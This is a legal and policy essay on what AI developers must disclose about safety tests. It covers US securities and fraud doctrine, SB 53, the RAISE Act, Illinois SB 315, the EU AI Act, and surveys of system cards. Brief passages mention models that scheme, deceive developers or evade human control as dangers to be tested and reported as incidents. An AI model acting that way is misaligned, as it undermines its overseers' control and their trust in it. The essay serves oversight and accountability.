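The U.S. Supreme Court clearly distinguished silence from half-truth in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including a heavy fuel oil with about 3% sulfur. In 2016 an international shipping body decided to cap the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% starting in 2020, which was bad news for companies storing that oil. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting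 less storage, partly because the market for the oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

Moab Partners, an investor, sued Macquarie under Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits false statements in connection with buying or selling securities. The rule also prohibits leaving out a material fact needed to keep the "statements made" from misleading. Moab argued that a separate regulation had required Macquarie to disclose known trends likely to affect its income, and that breaking this regulation was enough to violate Rule 10b-5(b).

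The Court unanimously disagreed. It defined a *pure omission* as saying nothing when the circumstances give the silence no special meaning, and held that Rule 10b-5(b) does not cover it. A plaintiff must identify a statement by the company and show that the missing fact made it misleading. Even a clear legal duty to disclose does not turn silence into a misleading statement. The Court did not decide whether the parts of Rule 10b-5 that deal with fraudulent schemes and practices cover pure omissions.

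The rule is different when a company sells securities to the public through a registration statement, the formal document it must file first. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable for leaving out a material fact that the law required it to include, even if nothing the document says is misleading. Investors do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

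Much of a system card is judgment, such as the view that a model is safe enough to release. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund*, Kagan (2015) explains when such an opinion can mislead. Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, said in a registration statement that it believed it was obeying the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares also sued.

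The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But readers also infer from an opinion something about how the speaker reached it. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors will probably assume that it has asked a lawyer. If it hasn't, the statement may be misleading even though the belief is sincere. A company need not mention every fact that points the other way. In Kagan's example, it could leave out the doubts of a single junior lawyer when six senior colleagues had none. To succeed, investors must identify particular facts about what the company knew, or about the inquiries it did or didn't make, that conflict with what a reasonable reader would take from the opinion.

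### Statements to officials and to consumers

Under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, it is a crime in any matter within the US federal government's jurisdiction to knowingly and willfully conceal a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device", or make a materially false, fictitious or fraudulent statement. These two offenses roughly correspond to what people call a cover-up and a whitewash, and the usual maximum for either is five years in prison.

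Courts have nevertheless required a duty to disclose before punishing concealment. David Safavian, an official at the agency that manages federal property, asked its ethics officers whether he could join a lobbyist on a golf trip to Scotland, and a jury found that he had concealed relevant facts about the lobbyist's dealings with the agency. In 2008 a federal appeals court in Washington threw out the concealment convictions because no clear legal rule obliges a person who voluntarily asks for ethics advice to reveal everything. A developer that voluntarily showed a federal agency some of its test results could make a similar argument.

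The false-statement part of § 1001 does not require a duty to disclose, but after *Thompson* a prosecutor might have difficulty arguing that a misleading but true statement is "false". The prosecutor could instead argue that the statement is "fraudulent", a word that appears in § 1001 but not in the statute in Thompson's case.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has an easier task because it need not prove intent, so even an honest mistake can be deceptive. Under its 1983 policy statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as doctors, the Commission asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Only the Commission can enforce the federal law that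 the statement interprets, but many states have similar laws that let consumers sue.

Even the FTC separates half-truth from pure omission. Its 1984 case against International Harvester concerned tractors that could spray hot fuel when someone loosened the fuel cap, causing severe burns. The company had not adequately warned farmers, but the Commission declined to call this deception because the company had simply said nothing about the hazard. It instead found the silence unlawful as an *unfair* practice, which required it to determine that the practice caused substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that its benefits didn't outweigh.

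### Prosecutors who hide evidence or use false evidence

Criminal trials are a useful comparison because American prosecutors have a duty to disclose from the start. But a prosecutor is tempted to hide evidence that would clear the accused, while an AI developer is tempted to hide evidence against its model.

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors withheld a statement in which John Brady's accomplice admitted to the actual killing. The Supreme Court held that suppressing evidence favourable to the accused violates the Constitution if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. To prove materiality under later cases, the defendant must show a reasonable probability that disclosing the evidence would have changed the result.

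*Napue v. Illinois* (1959) concerned false evidence. A witness testified that nobody had promised him anything in return for his testimony. The prosecutor had promised to seek a shorter sentence for him but did not correct the lie. The Court reversed the conviction. The test in such cases is easier for the defendant to meet, because it requires only a reasonable likelihood that the false testimony could have affected the jury's judgment. In *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025), the Court confirmed that the prosecution then has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the falsehood did not contribute to the verdict.

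The *Napue* rule is harder for a defendant to use in one respect, because he must prove that the prosecutor knew the testimony was false. But once he has proved that, courts overturn convictions more readily for false evidence than for suppressed evidence. They apply the same rule to half-truths. In *Alcorta v. Texas* (1957), the defendant had killed his wife, and the prosecutor had told a witness who had been having an affair with her not to volunteer that fact. The witness described a casual friendship, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because his testimony as a whole had given the jury a false impression.

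The difference between the two tests would matter to an AI developer if courts ever applied something like them to safety results. Suppose a model scores 12% on a bare hacking test and 45% on a much stronger one, and the developer's alarm threshold is 50%. Publishing the 45% might not have changed the decision to release the model, so under a *Brady*-style test, omitting it could be excusable. Under a *Napue*-style test, a developer that knowingly used the 12% to mislead would be at fault if the false impression *could* have affected the decision, which is much easier to show.

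### Which of the four system cards would be unlawful?

In the earlier invented example, the model scored 12% on a bare hacking test and 61% on a stronger one, against a threshold of 50%. Of the four possible cards, one omitted hacking, one reported "12%, below our threshold", one gave the 12% and the test conditions but no conclusion, and one gave both scores.

"12%, below our threshold" is the easiest card to attack, because each half of the phrase is true and the whole is misleading, much as in Kylsant's prospectus. What a claimant would have to add depends on who is complaining:

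| Who complains | What they would have to show besides the misleading sentence |
|---|---|
| A business customer suing for deceit | The developer knew or recklessly ignored that the sentence would mislead; the customer justifiably relied on it and lost money |
| A shareholder suing under Rule 10b-5(b) | Intent or recklessness; a purchase or sale of shares; reliance and a resulting loss |
| A prosecutor in England | Dishonesty, knowledge that the sentence was or might be misleading, and intent to gain money or cause a loss |
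| A US prosecutor using § 1001 | A knowing and willful statement in a federal matter, and a court willing to call it false or fraudulent |
| The FTC | The sentence was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices |

Materiality could be an obstacle. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot for help with essays may not care whether it can break into computers, and a security firm might prefer the higher score. A hospital that plans to give the model access to its own network has a much better claim. But the people most endangered by a model that is good at hacking are the strangers whose computers it might attack. They have bought nothing and probably never saw the system card, so none of the claims in the table fits them well. If someone is physically hurt, an ordinary negligence claim may be easier because, as Abrahamson noted, courts have been more willing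 to impose liability for careless statements that cause injury than for those that cause only financial loss.

The developer's best defence would be that its threshold was always meant for bare tests. If it had said so publicly, a reasonable reader would not read much into "below our threshold", and the claim against the developer would be weaker. If only the staff knew, the phrase would still suggest to outsiders that the model lacked the dangerous ability. The developer might also say that it distrusted the 61%, perhaps because of a fault in the scoring. If it sincerely did, it might escape a claim for deceit, but the FTC could still act.

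If the developer got the 61% result a week after publishing the card, the card was honest when it appeared. Under § 551 the developer would then have to correct it for a customer who was about to sign a contract, but not for one whose deal was already complete. A developer that avoided running the stronger test could still face liability when selling shares to the public. If its registration statement repeated the card's reassurance, the reasoning in *Omnicare* could apply, because the tests a company did not run are among the facts that can make its opinion misleading.

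The card that gives 12% with the conditions and draws no conclusion is harder to judge. A court that judged it by its effect on specialists might not find it misleading, but giving one result can suggest that there are no others. The Maryland Court of Special Appeals mentions a 1914 Kentucky case in which a seller told the buyer about one cemetery on the land but not another. The Kentucky court found that this created a false impression of full disclosure. The card would look more like that seller's half-disclosure if the developer gave it a heading such as "Results of our hacking tests". It would look less like it if the developer stated that it had run other tests and was not reporting them.

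Saying nothing about hacking is the safest legal choice, as long as nothing else in the card makes that silence misleading. A shareholder would have no statement to challenge, and a customer would have to show that the company had a duty to disclose under § 551. The customer's best argument might be that publishing hacking results has become a custom of the trade, but a court could well decide that the custom creates no obligation. If the card says that the company tested for every serious danger and found no cause for concern, leaving out the hacking results makes that statement a half-truth. If staff deleted the logs of the stronger test before a customer came to inspect them, the customer could claim active concealment under § 550 without proving a duty to disclose.

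If a card reports both scores and describes the hacking results accurately, nobody would have a legal claim over those results. The card could still mislead readers about something else, such as how well the model's safeguards work.

In most of these cases the defendant would be the company. Individuals may also be liable. An employee who knowingly misleads a customer can commit deceit, and under section 12 of the *Fraud Act 2006* a director or manager who consents to or connives at the company's offence is also guilty. Outside evaluators are harder to hold liable. The accountants in Oregon remained at risk of liability because they had dealt with the bank face to face. But in a Massachusetts case reprinted in Harvard's *B. Economic Harm*, an auditor owed no duty to an outside investor who said it had relied on the audit report. If the evaluator and the developer write a report together,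 it may also be unclear which of them made a given statement.

### Does the law reward saying less?

These results look perverse because a developer that publishes the 12% with honest conditions takes some legal risk, while one that publishes nothing about hacking takes almost none. A cautious lawyer would advise leaving the subject out, and the public would learn less than it does now. Moab made a similar complaint in its case against Macquarie, warning of "broad immunity" for companies that fraudulently omit what the law requires them to disclose.

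The U.S. Supreme Court replied that investors can still sue over half-truths and that the regulator can still punish a company for breaking its disclosure rules. Regulatory enforcement works for companies subject to such rules, provided the regulator has the time and the evidence, but it helps little where no rule requires disclosure.

A broader reply is that a general duty to disclose would have no clear limit. The seller in the Wisconsin case argued that it would have to list every conceivable condition in and around a property or face a lawsuit. The FTC similarly argued in International Harvester that consumers may hold mistaken beliefs about any number of things, and no seller can correct them all. A large AI developer runs many tests during training, most of them on unfinished versions of a model. If it had to publish every result that somebody might later think important, it would either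 publish everything, making the 61% hard to find among thousands of other numbers, or spend its time guessing which results a judge would consider important. A half-truth rule is easier to follow because what the developer chooses to say limits what it must add.

This is an argument only against a duty to disclose everything. The Wisconsin court was not persuaded by the seller's warnings, because the duty it was creating covered only important facts that the seller knew and an ordinary home buyer couldn't discover. Section 11 also avoids the problem, because other laws and regulations specify what a registration statement must contain. Lawmakers could similarly require AI developers to publish specific results, such as a released model's highest score on any hacking test, along with the conditions of the test.

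How much the present rules discourage openness also depends on how readers react to omissions. If customers and journalists punish a developer for leaving hacking out of its system card, as the theory of unravelling predicts, the developer has a commercial reason to mention it, and the rule against half-truths then pushes it to say enough to avoid misleading them. If they do not notice the omission, no commercial pressure offsets the legal reason to stay silent.

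## What must AI developers publish, and what may they keep back?

Under the general law, a developer usually takes little risk by saying nothing about a bad test result. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have tried to change this by requiring the largest developers to report on their safety tests, and have also set penalties for misleading information. As of December 2026, the Californian and European rules are in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

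### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025), took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall only on *large* frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

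A large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how it sets danger thresholds, tests its models against them and uses outside evaluators. Each time it releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes:

1. the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework;
2. "the results of those assessments";
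3. "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved";
4. the other steps it took to follow its framework for that model.

Developers can use a system card as the report. These duties are meant to stop developers from withholding results, but they don't apply to smaller frontier developers, which only have to publish basic facts such as the release date and the intended uses.

The law also bars frontier developers of any size from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their own frameworks. A statement is exempt only if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere but careless statement can still break the law.

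California doesn't have to prove that anybody relied on the statement or lost money, so its Attorney General can act even if no customer or shareholder has a claim. This partly fills a gap in the general law, which offers almost nothing to strangers whose computers a model might attack, although a penalty wouldn't compensate the victims.

The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The model must contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight"; or evade human control. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network seems to fall outside the cyberattack clause, because a human is directing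 the attack. A developer accused of understating a hacking score might therefore reply that the test measured help to human attackers and did not concern catastrophic risk. That reply would be weak if the developer's own framework used the test to measure catastrophic risk.

### What SB 53 lets developers keep back

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers who see a marked redaction at least know that something is missing, so they are harder to mislead. But a developer that leaves a result out of a summary hasn't redacted anything, so it doesn't have to mark the omission.

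SB 53 requires no public report on a model that a company uses only internally. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The Office must restrict access to these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders may therefore learn nothing about the risks of a company's most capable model if the company never releases it.

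Developers must also report *critical safety incidents* to the Office within 15 days of discovering them. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count as an incident.

SB 53 partly makes up for this by protecting some of the people who know about the hidden results. A developer may not punish employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It doesn't mention journalists.

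Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller developers, so one that misleads the public breaks the law without facing a penalty under that clause.

SB 53 changes what a developer must publish in the invented case of a model that scored 12% on a bare hacking test and 61% with ten attempts and tools. If a large developer ran both tests under its framework, as part of its assessment of catastrophic risk, a system card that omitted hacking would break the duty to report results. A card that gave the 12% with its conditions and drew no conclusion would probably break it too, even if it misled no one, because a summary of the results could hardly leave out the worst one, the 61%. A card that described the result as "12%, below our threshold" would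 probably break both the reporting duty and the ban on misleading statements.

If the framework required only the bare test, and researchers got the 61% in a separate experiment, the reporting duty might not cover the higher score. Reporting "12%, below our threshold" could still be misleading, but leaving out the 61% would be much easier to defend. A developer that writes its own framework therefore has a good deal of control over what it must later disclose.

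### New York and Illinois

New York's law closely follows California's. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, the governor signed the original in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same four summaries as SB 53 and has the same ban on misleading statements, good-faith exception and redaction rules. Large developers must send their summaries on internal use to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue.

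An earlier version of the RAISE Act also required outside audits. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that this requirement disappeared after months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, and its maximum penalties match New York's, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has nearly the same reporting duty and ban on misleading statements as the other two states' laws. It also kept an audit requirement, under which every large developer must hire an independent auditor once a year from 2028.

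Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the findings. The developer must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and take no notes. The developer must publish the audit report, with "appropriate redactions", within 30 days of receiving it.

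The Illinois audit covers both withholding and misleading statements, because the auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains both the reporting duty and the ban. An auditor who found the 61% in the developer's files could compare it with the public card. But the auditor judges whether the company complied with the law, not whether the model is safe. A company could pass with weak tests if its framework called for them and it described them accurately. Even state officials who request the audit report receive a redacted copy.

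A bill before the New York State Assembly (2026) would go further by having a verifier check each year whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its statements to the public or the government conflicted with the verifier's findings. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary. Lawmakers introduced the bill in July 2026 and sent it to a committee.

### The European Union

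The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose *systemic risk*. It presumes such a risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Companies must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies.

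The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to explain how companies can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused.

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a company gives the AI Office a detailed Model Report by the time it puts a model on the EU market. The report covers the company's evaluation results and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the company can't pick the most reassuring ones. Under the chapter, testers should also try hard enough to get as much out of the model as likely misusers could. A company could hardly meet that standard by trying once without tools if attackers would have tools and time.

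Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires companies to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model as well. A company may skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptably safe. It may also skip it if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The Model Report must include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements permit.

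The public may see far less than the AI Office. A company publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove commercially sensitive details.

Under the Act's timetable, the duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could fine these companies from 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, hundreds of times the maximum for one violation in California.

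The Commission can impose this fine on a company that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The word "incomplete" extends the provision to withheld results as well as half-truths. But the provision protects only the regulator, not the general reader. A company that gave the AI Office both hacking scores but published only the 12% score would not violate it, though it might violate other rules, such as consumer law.

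| Provision | What it targets | Who gets the information | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: transparency report | Withholding | The public | January 2026 |
| SB 53: ban on misleading statements | Misleading exculpation | Not a reporting duty | January 2026 |
| SB 53: summaries on internal use | Withholding | State officials | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act: New York's versions of these three | Both | The public or state officials | January 2027 |
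| SB 315: annual audit | Both | The auditor; the public and the state, with redactions | January 2028 |
| EU Code: Model Report and outside evaluation | Withholding | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act: fines for bad information | Both | The Commission | August 2026 |

### Telling a government instead of the public

Some results are dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a model found flaws in banking software would help attackers find them too. Reporting them to a government instead avoids most of this problem and takes away a developer's best excuse for silence. A government may also have experts who can interpret a score that would confuse most readers, and the power to act on it. But the public then has to trust both the developer and the government.

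The US federal framework relies almost entirely on disclosure to the government. In his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a highly capable model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government assesses the model through a classified process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing.

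Officials with access to a model can give it tools and ten attempts and find the 61% themselves, without seeing the developer's test results, so a developer gains less by hiding that result. But the order's benchmarking covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so it would not reveal a hidden result about biological weapons.

The public can't judge the value of the government's assessment. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing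 Framework*.

Because of this secrecy, a developer could truthfully announce that the government examined its model before release and mislead readers about its safety while telling them almost nothing about it. Many will assume that the model passed something, but they can't find out what the test was, whether it had a pass mark or whether officials raised objections.

Governments also have interests. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. An administration that wants a model released, or wants a disfavoured company to struggle, might be selective about which results it mentions.

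Sharing results can also hurt the developer. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. It points out that the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market ten days after the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that expects a high hacking score to delay its launch has less reason to share that score voluntarily.

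Federal secrecy may also limit what states can require. SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If such a contract barred the developer from publishing certain findings, Californians might never see them.

The US government is also moving towards outside checks. On 3 December 2026, the administration and AI company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of an accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord is nonbinding, so a company that misses this deadline won't break any law by doing so.

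### Developers that sell shares

Securities law adds further rules for some developers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta are both publicly traded, and investors may be able to sue under Rule 10b-5 if either company misleads them about the safety of a model. The rule also covers private share sales, so it protects the investors who have put billions of dollars into OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that offers shares to the public also faces the stricter rules for registration statements.

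The misleading fact must still be material to investors. Alphabet earns so much from advertising that a single hacking score might not affect the value of its shares. The same score could matter much more to investors in a company that sells little except AI models, especially if a government might block the model's release.

### Does a ban on misleading statements encourage silence?

The general law's rule against half-truths can give developers a reason to say less, and critics can object to SB 53's ban on misleading statements on the same grounds. The usual reply is that developers who are required to report cannot stay silent.

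An example with invented figures shows how far that reply holds. Suppose that publishing a detailed account of a model's hacking ability carries a 5% chance of a $1 million penalty, because some sentence in it may turn out to mislead. The expected cost is $50,000. If the law does not require a report, a company that cares only about penalties will withhold the account, since withholding it carries no penalty. If the law does require a report, regulators can easily see that the account is missing. Suppose that omitting it carries a 50% chance of the same penalty. The expected cost of omission is then $500,000, so the same company should publish.

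But the company need not publish the detailed account. If two accurate sentences carry only a 1% chance of a penalty, their expected cost is $10,000, and the company will prefer them to both silence and detail. Requiring a report therefore gives a company that would have stayed silent a reason to be brief. SB 53 requires only summaries, and it encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices.

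The reply also doesn't work for smaller frontier developers. SB 53 bars them from misleading the public about catastrophic risk but doesn't require them to summarize their assessments, so they can stay silent. However, the law's penalty clause doesn't cover them, so the ban gives them little reason to fear speaking.

A large developer can also disclose less by testing less, since it must report only on the assessments it carried out. A company can face a penalty for skipping a test promised in its framework, but it could have written a vaguer framework that didn't promise the test. Europe's Code makes this harder because it sets standards for the tests themselves.

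The good-faith exception protects developers who publish carefully more than the critics suggest. A developer that describes its tests honestly and takes reasonable care has a defence even if a sentence later proves misleading. The exception doesn't spare a developer the cost of an investigation, and nobody can be sure how a court will interpret "reasonable".

So far the ban has not stopped all developers from publishing unfavourable findings. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, included some, such as the models' strong hacking abilities. But Anthropic is only one company, and it has commercial reasons to advertise a model's skill at hacking and a reputation for caution to protect. Comparing system cards from before and after SB 53 took effect would provide better evidence, because it would show whether developers now describe fewer tests or give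 fewer details about how they ran them.

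## What do developers' published evaluations leave out?

The largest American developers now publish at least some results on most of the commonly tested dangers, while several other companies publish none. Developers that report results often omit details readers need to interpret them. Surveys can measure these gaps fairly well but seldom reveal the reasons for them.

### What a complete report would contain

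To measure what is missing, researchers first need a list of what should be there. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew one up for chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Their standard covers benchmarks, which are tests with a fixed set of questions or tasks. For a typical benchmark it has just over twenty items, in six groups:

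1. relevance: which threat the test bears on, what score would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and a sample question with the model's answer;
2. construction and grading: how many questions there are, how testers score them, and how they check the graders, whether people or other models;
3. elicitation: the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the techniques used;
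4. performance: average or best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other test conditions;
5. comparison: how well people do on the same test, or why a human comparison would not make sense;
6. interpretation: the overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what they meant.

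In the invented example, a model scored 12% on a bare hacking test and 61% on a stronger one. A developer following this list would have to describe the elicitation and include the 61% under results from other test conditions, rather than report only "12%, below our threshold". The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) apply a broader standard to AI tests of every kind. They reviewed 52 papers to list what a report should cover, from the test's goals and design to how others can repeat it, and built software that checks for 28 of these details. Across 635 benchmarks, the median benchmark had 10.7% of the 28 details documented, or about three.

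They also looked for the few settings needed to rerun a test, such as the limit on the length of the model's answers and the "temperature", which controls how random those answers are. At least one of these settings was missing from 96.5% of about 50,000 reported results. Developers and outsiders had both reported results for 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark. For these, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers supplied none.

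These figures may exaggerate the problem, because the software draws on leaderboards, common testing tools and volunteers' submissions, and may miss details that a developer has published in a long system card. But the missing settings probably matter. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Readers can rarely make that comparison, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

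### Which dangers developers report on

Other surveys look at whether developers report on a danger at all. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered public documents up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven outside experts graded the companies using evidence on 37 indicators. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

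The grades are judgments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the graders share its concerns. The evidence behind the grades is easier to check because it lists the tests each company reported for its main model. An earlier table from the institute did the same for seven companies in 2025.

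Both documents cover four kinds of danger: chemical and biological weapons, hacking, automated AI research, and scheming, in which a model deceives people or evades their control. The following table shows how many of the four each company reported testing for.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 (Claude Opus 4) | 4 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Google DeepMind | 4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 4 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
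| OpenAI | 4 (o3) | 4 (GPT-5.5) |
| Meta | 2 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 4 (Muse Spark) |
| xAI | 0 (Grok 3) | 3 (Grok 4.1) |
| DeepSeek | 0 (R1) | 0 (V4) |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | 0 (GLM-4) | 0 (GLM-5) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not covered | 0 (Qwen 3.5 Max) |
| Mistral | not covered | 0 (Mistral Large 3) |

For the seven companies in both surveys, the total rose from 14 out of 28 to 19. All of the increase came from Meta and xAI. California's reporting law, SB 53, took effect between the two surveys, but it can't explain the whole increase, because xAI's card for Grok 4.1 dates from November 2025, before the law applied. xAI may have been preparing for the law, however.

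In a simple count, one benchmark score counts the same as thirty pages of analysis. In 2025 Anthropic devoted 36 pages of its card to severe risks, while Meta devoted one page, with no figures. In 2026 xAI's only evidence on hacking was two benchmarks. Z.ai published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, but it gets no credit for hacking in the table because it presented the score as a sign of the model's skill and didn't assess the risk.

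The leading companies' reports had gaps too. None of the nine companies reported a *human uplift trial* for the model in the survey. In such a trial, researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task, or a safe substitute for it, with and without the model's help. This is closer to the real question than a benchmark, but it is slow and expensive. Anthropic had run two such trials on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's card did not mention any tests of manipulation. The Future of Life Institute also found no public sign that any of the nine had hired outsiders to check the accuracy and quality of its internal tests. (Several did let outsiders run tests of their own.)

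Even a complete card can also come too late if it is published at release, because the model could have harmed people before then. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad use inside the company had begun.

### Wider surveys

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, tests and users. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but companies had not necessarily become more secretive. According to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers had made several indicators stricter. The 13 companies they scored also included DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time.

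According to the index, companies usually disclosed some evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but gave limited information about the methods, the involvement of outsiders and how to reproduce the results. Reuel and colleagues found much the same with a different method, so the pattern is less likely to come from either group's choice of measure.

Even when a model has a card, the card may say little about safety testing. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models that anyone can run and modify. All but two had a card, and about three-quarters of the models had fields about safety. But the safety sections often contained only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content",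 and did not describe the tests or the failures observed. More popular models did not have noticeably fuller documentation. Some of the 500 are probably too weak to need tests for severe dangers, so these figures are not a count of missing hacking or weapons results.

People use image and video generators to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) checked the public documents for 14 widely used generators. Five, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no card. Of the nine cards, only those for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 reported on child safety and CSAM. DALL-E 3's card covered explicit content in general, and the other six covered none of these subjects.

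Kale and colleagues warn that a company may have safeguards it has not documented. It is also illegal in the United States to generate such images, even for a safety test, so developers report either testing related but lawful concepts or avoiding the tests altogether. A company may therefore have no result to publish because it obeyed the law.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and later releases without results

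The best-known case of a missing model card is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released to the public in March 2025 without one. In July 2023, Google and six other companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, including the safety tests they had run. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release, and then a longer version.

The longer card had 17 pages, according to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 table. Eight dealt with severe risks and half a page with outside testing. Google considered the release a "Preview" and said that a detailed technical report would follow once the Gemini 2.5 series was generally available. Although it is reasonable to wait until a model is finished before writing a full report, people could already use the preview, including anyone planning a cyberattack.

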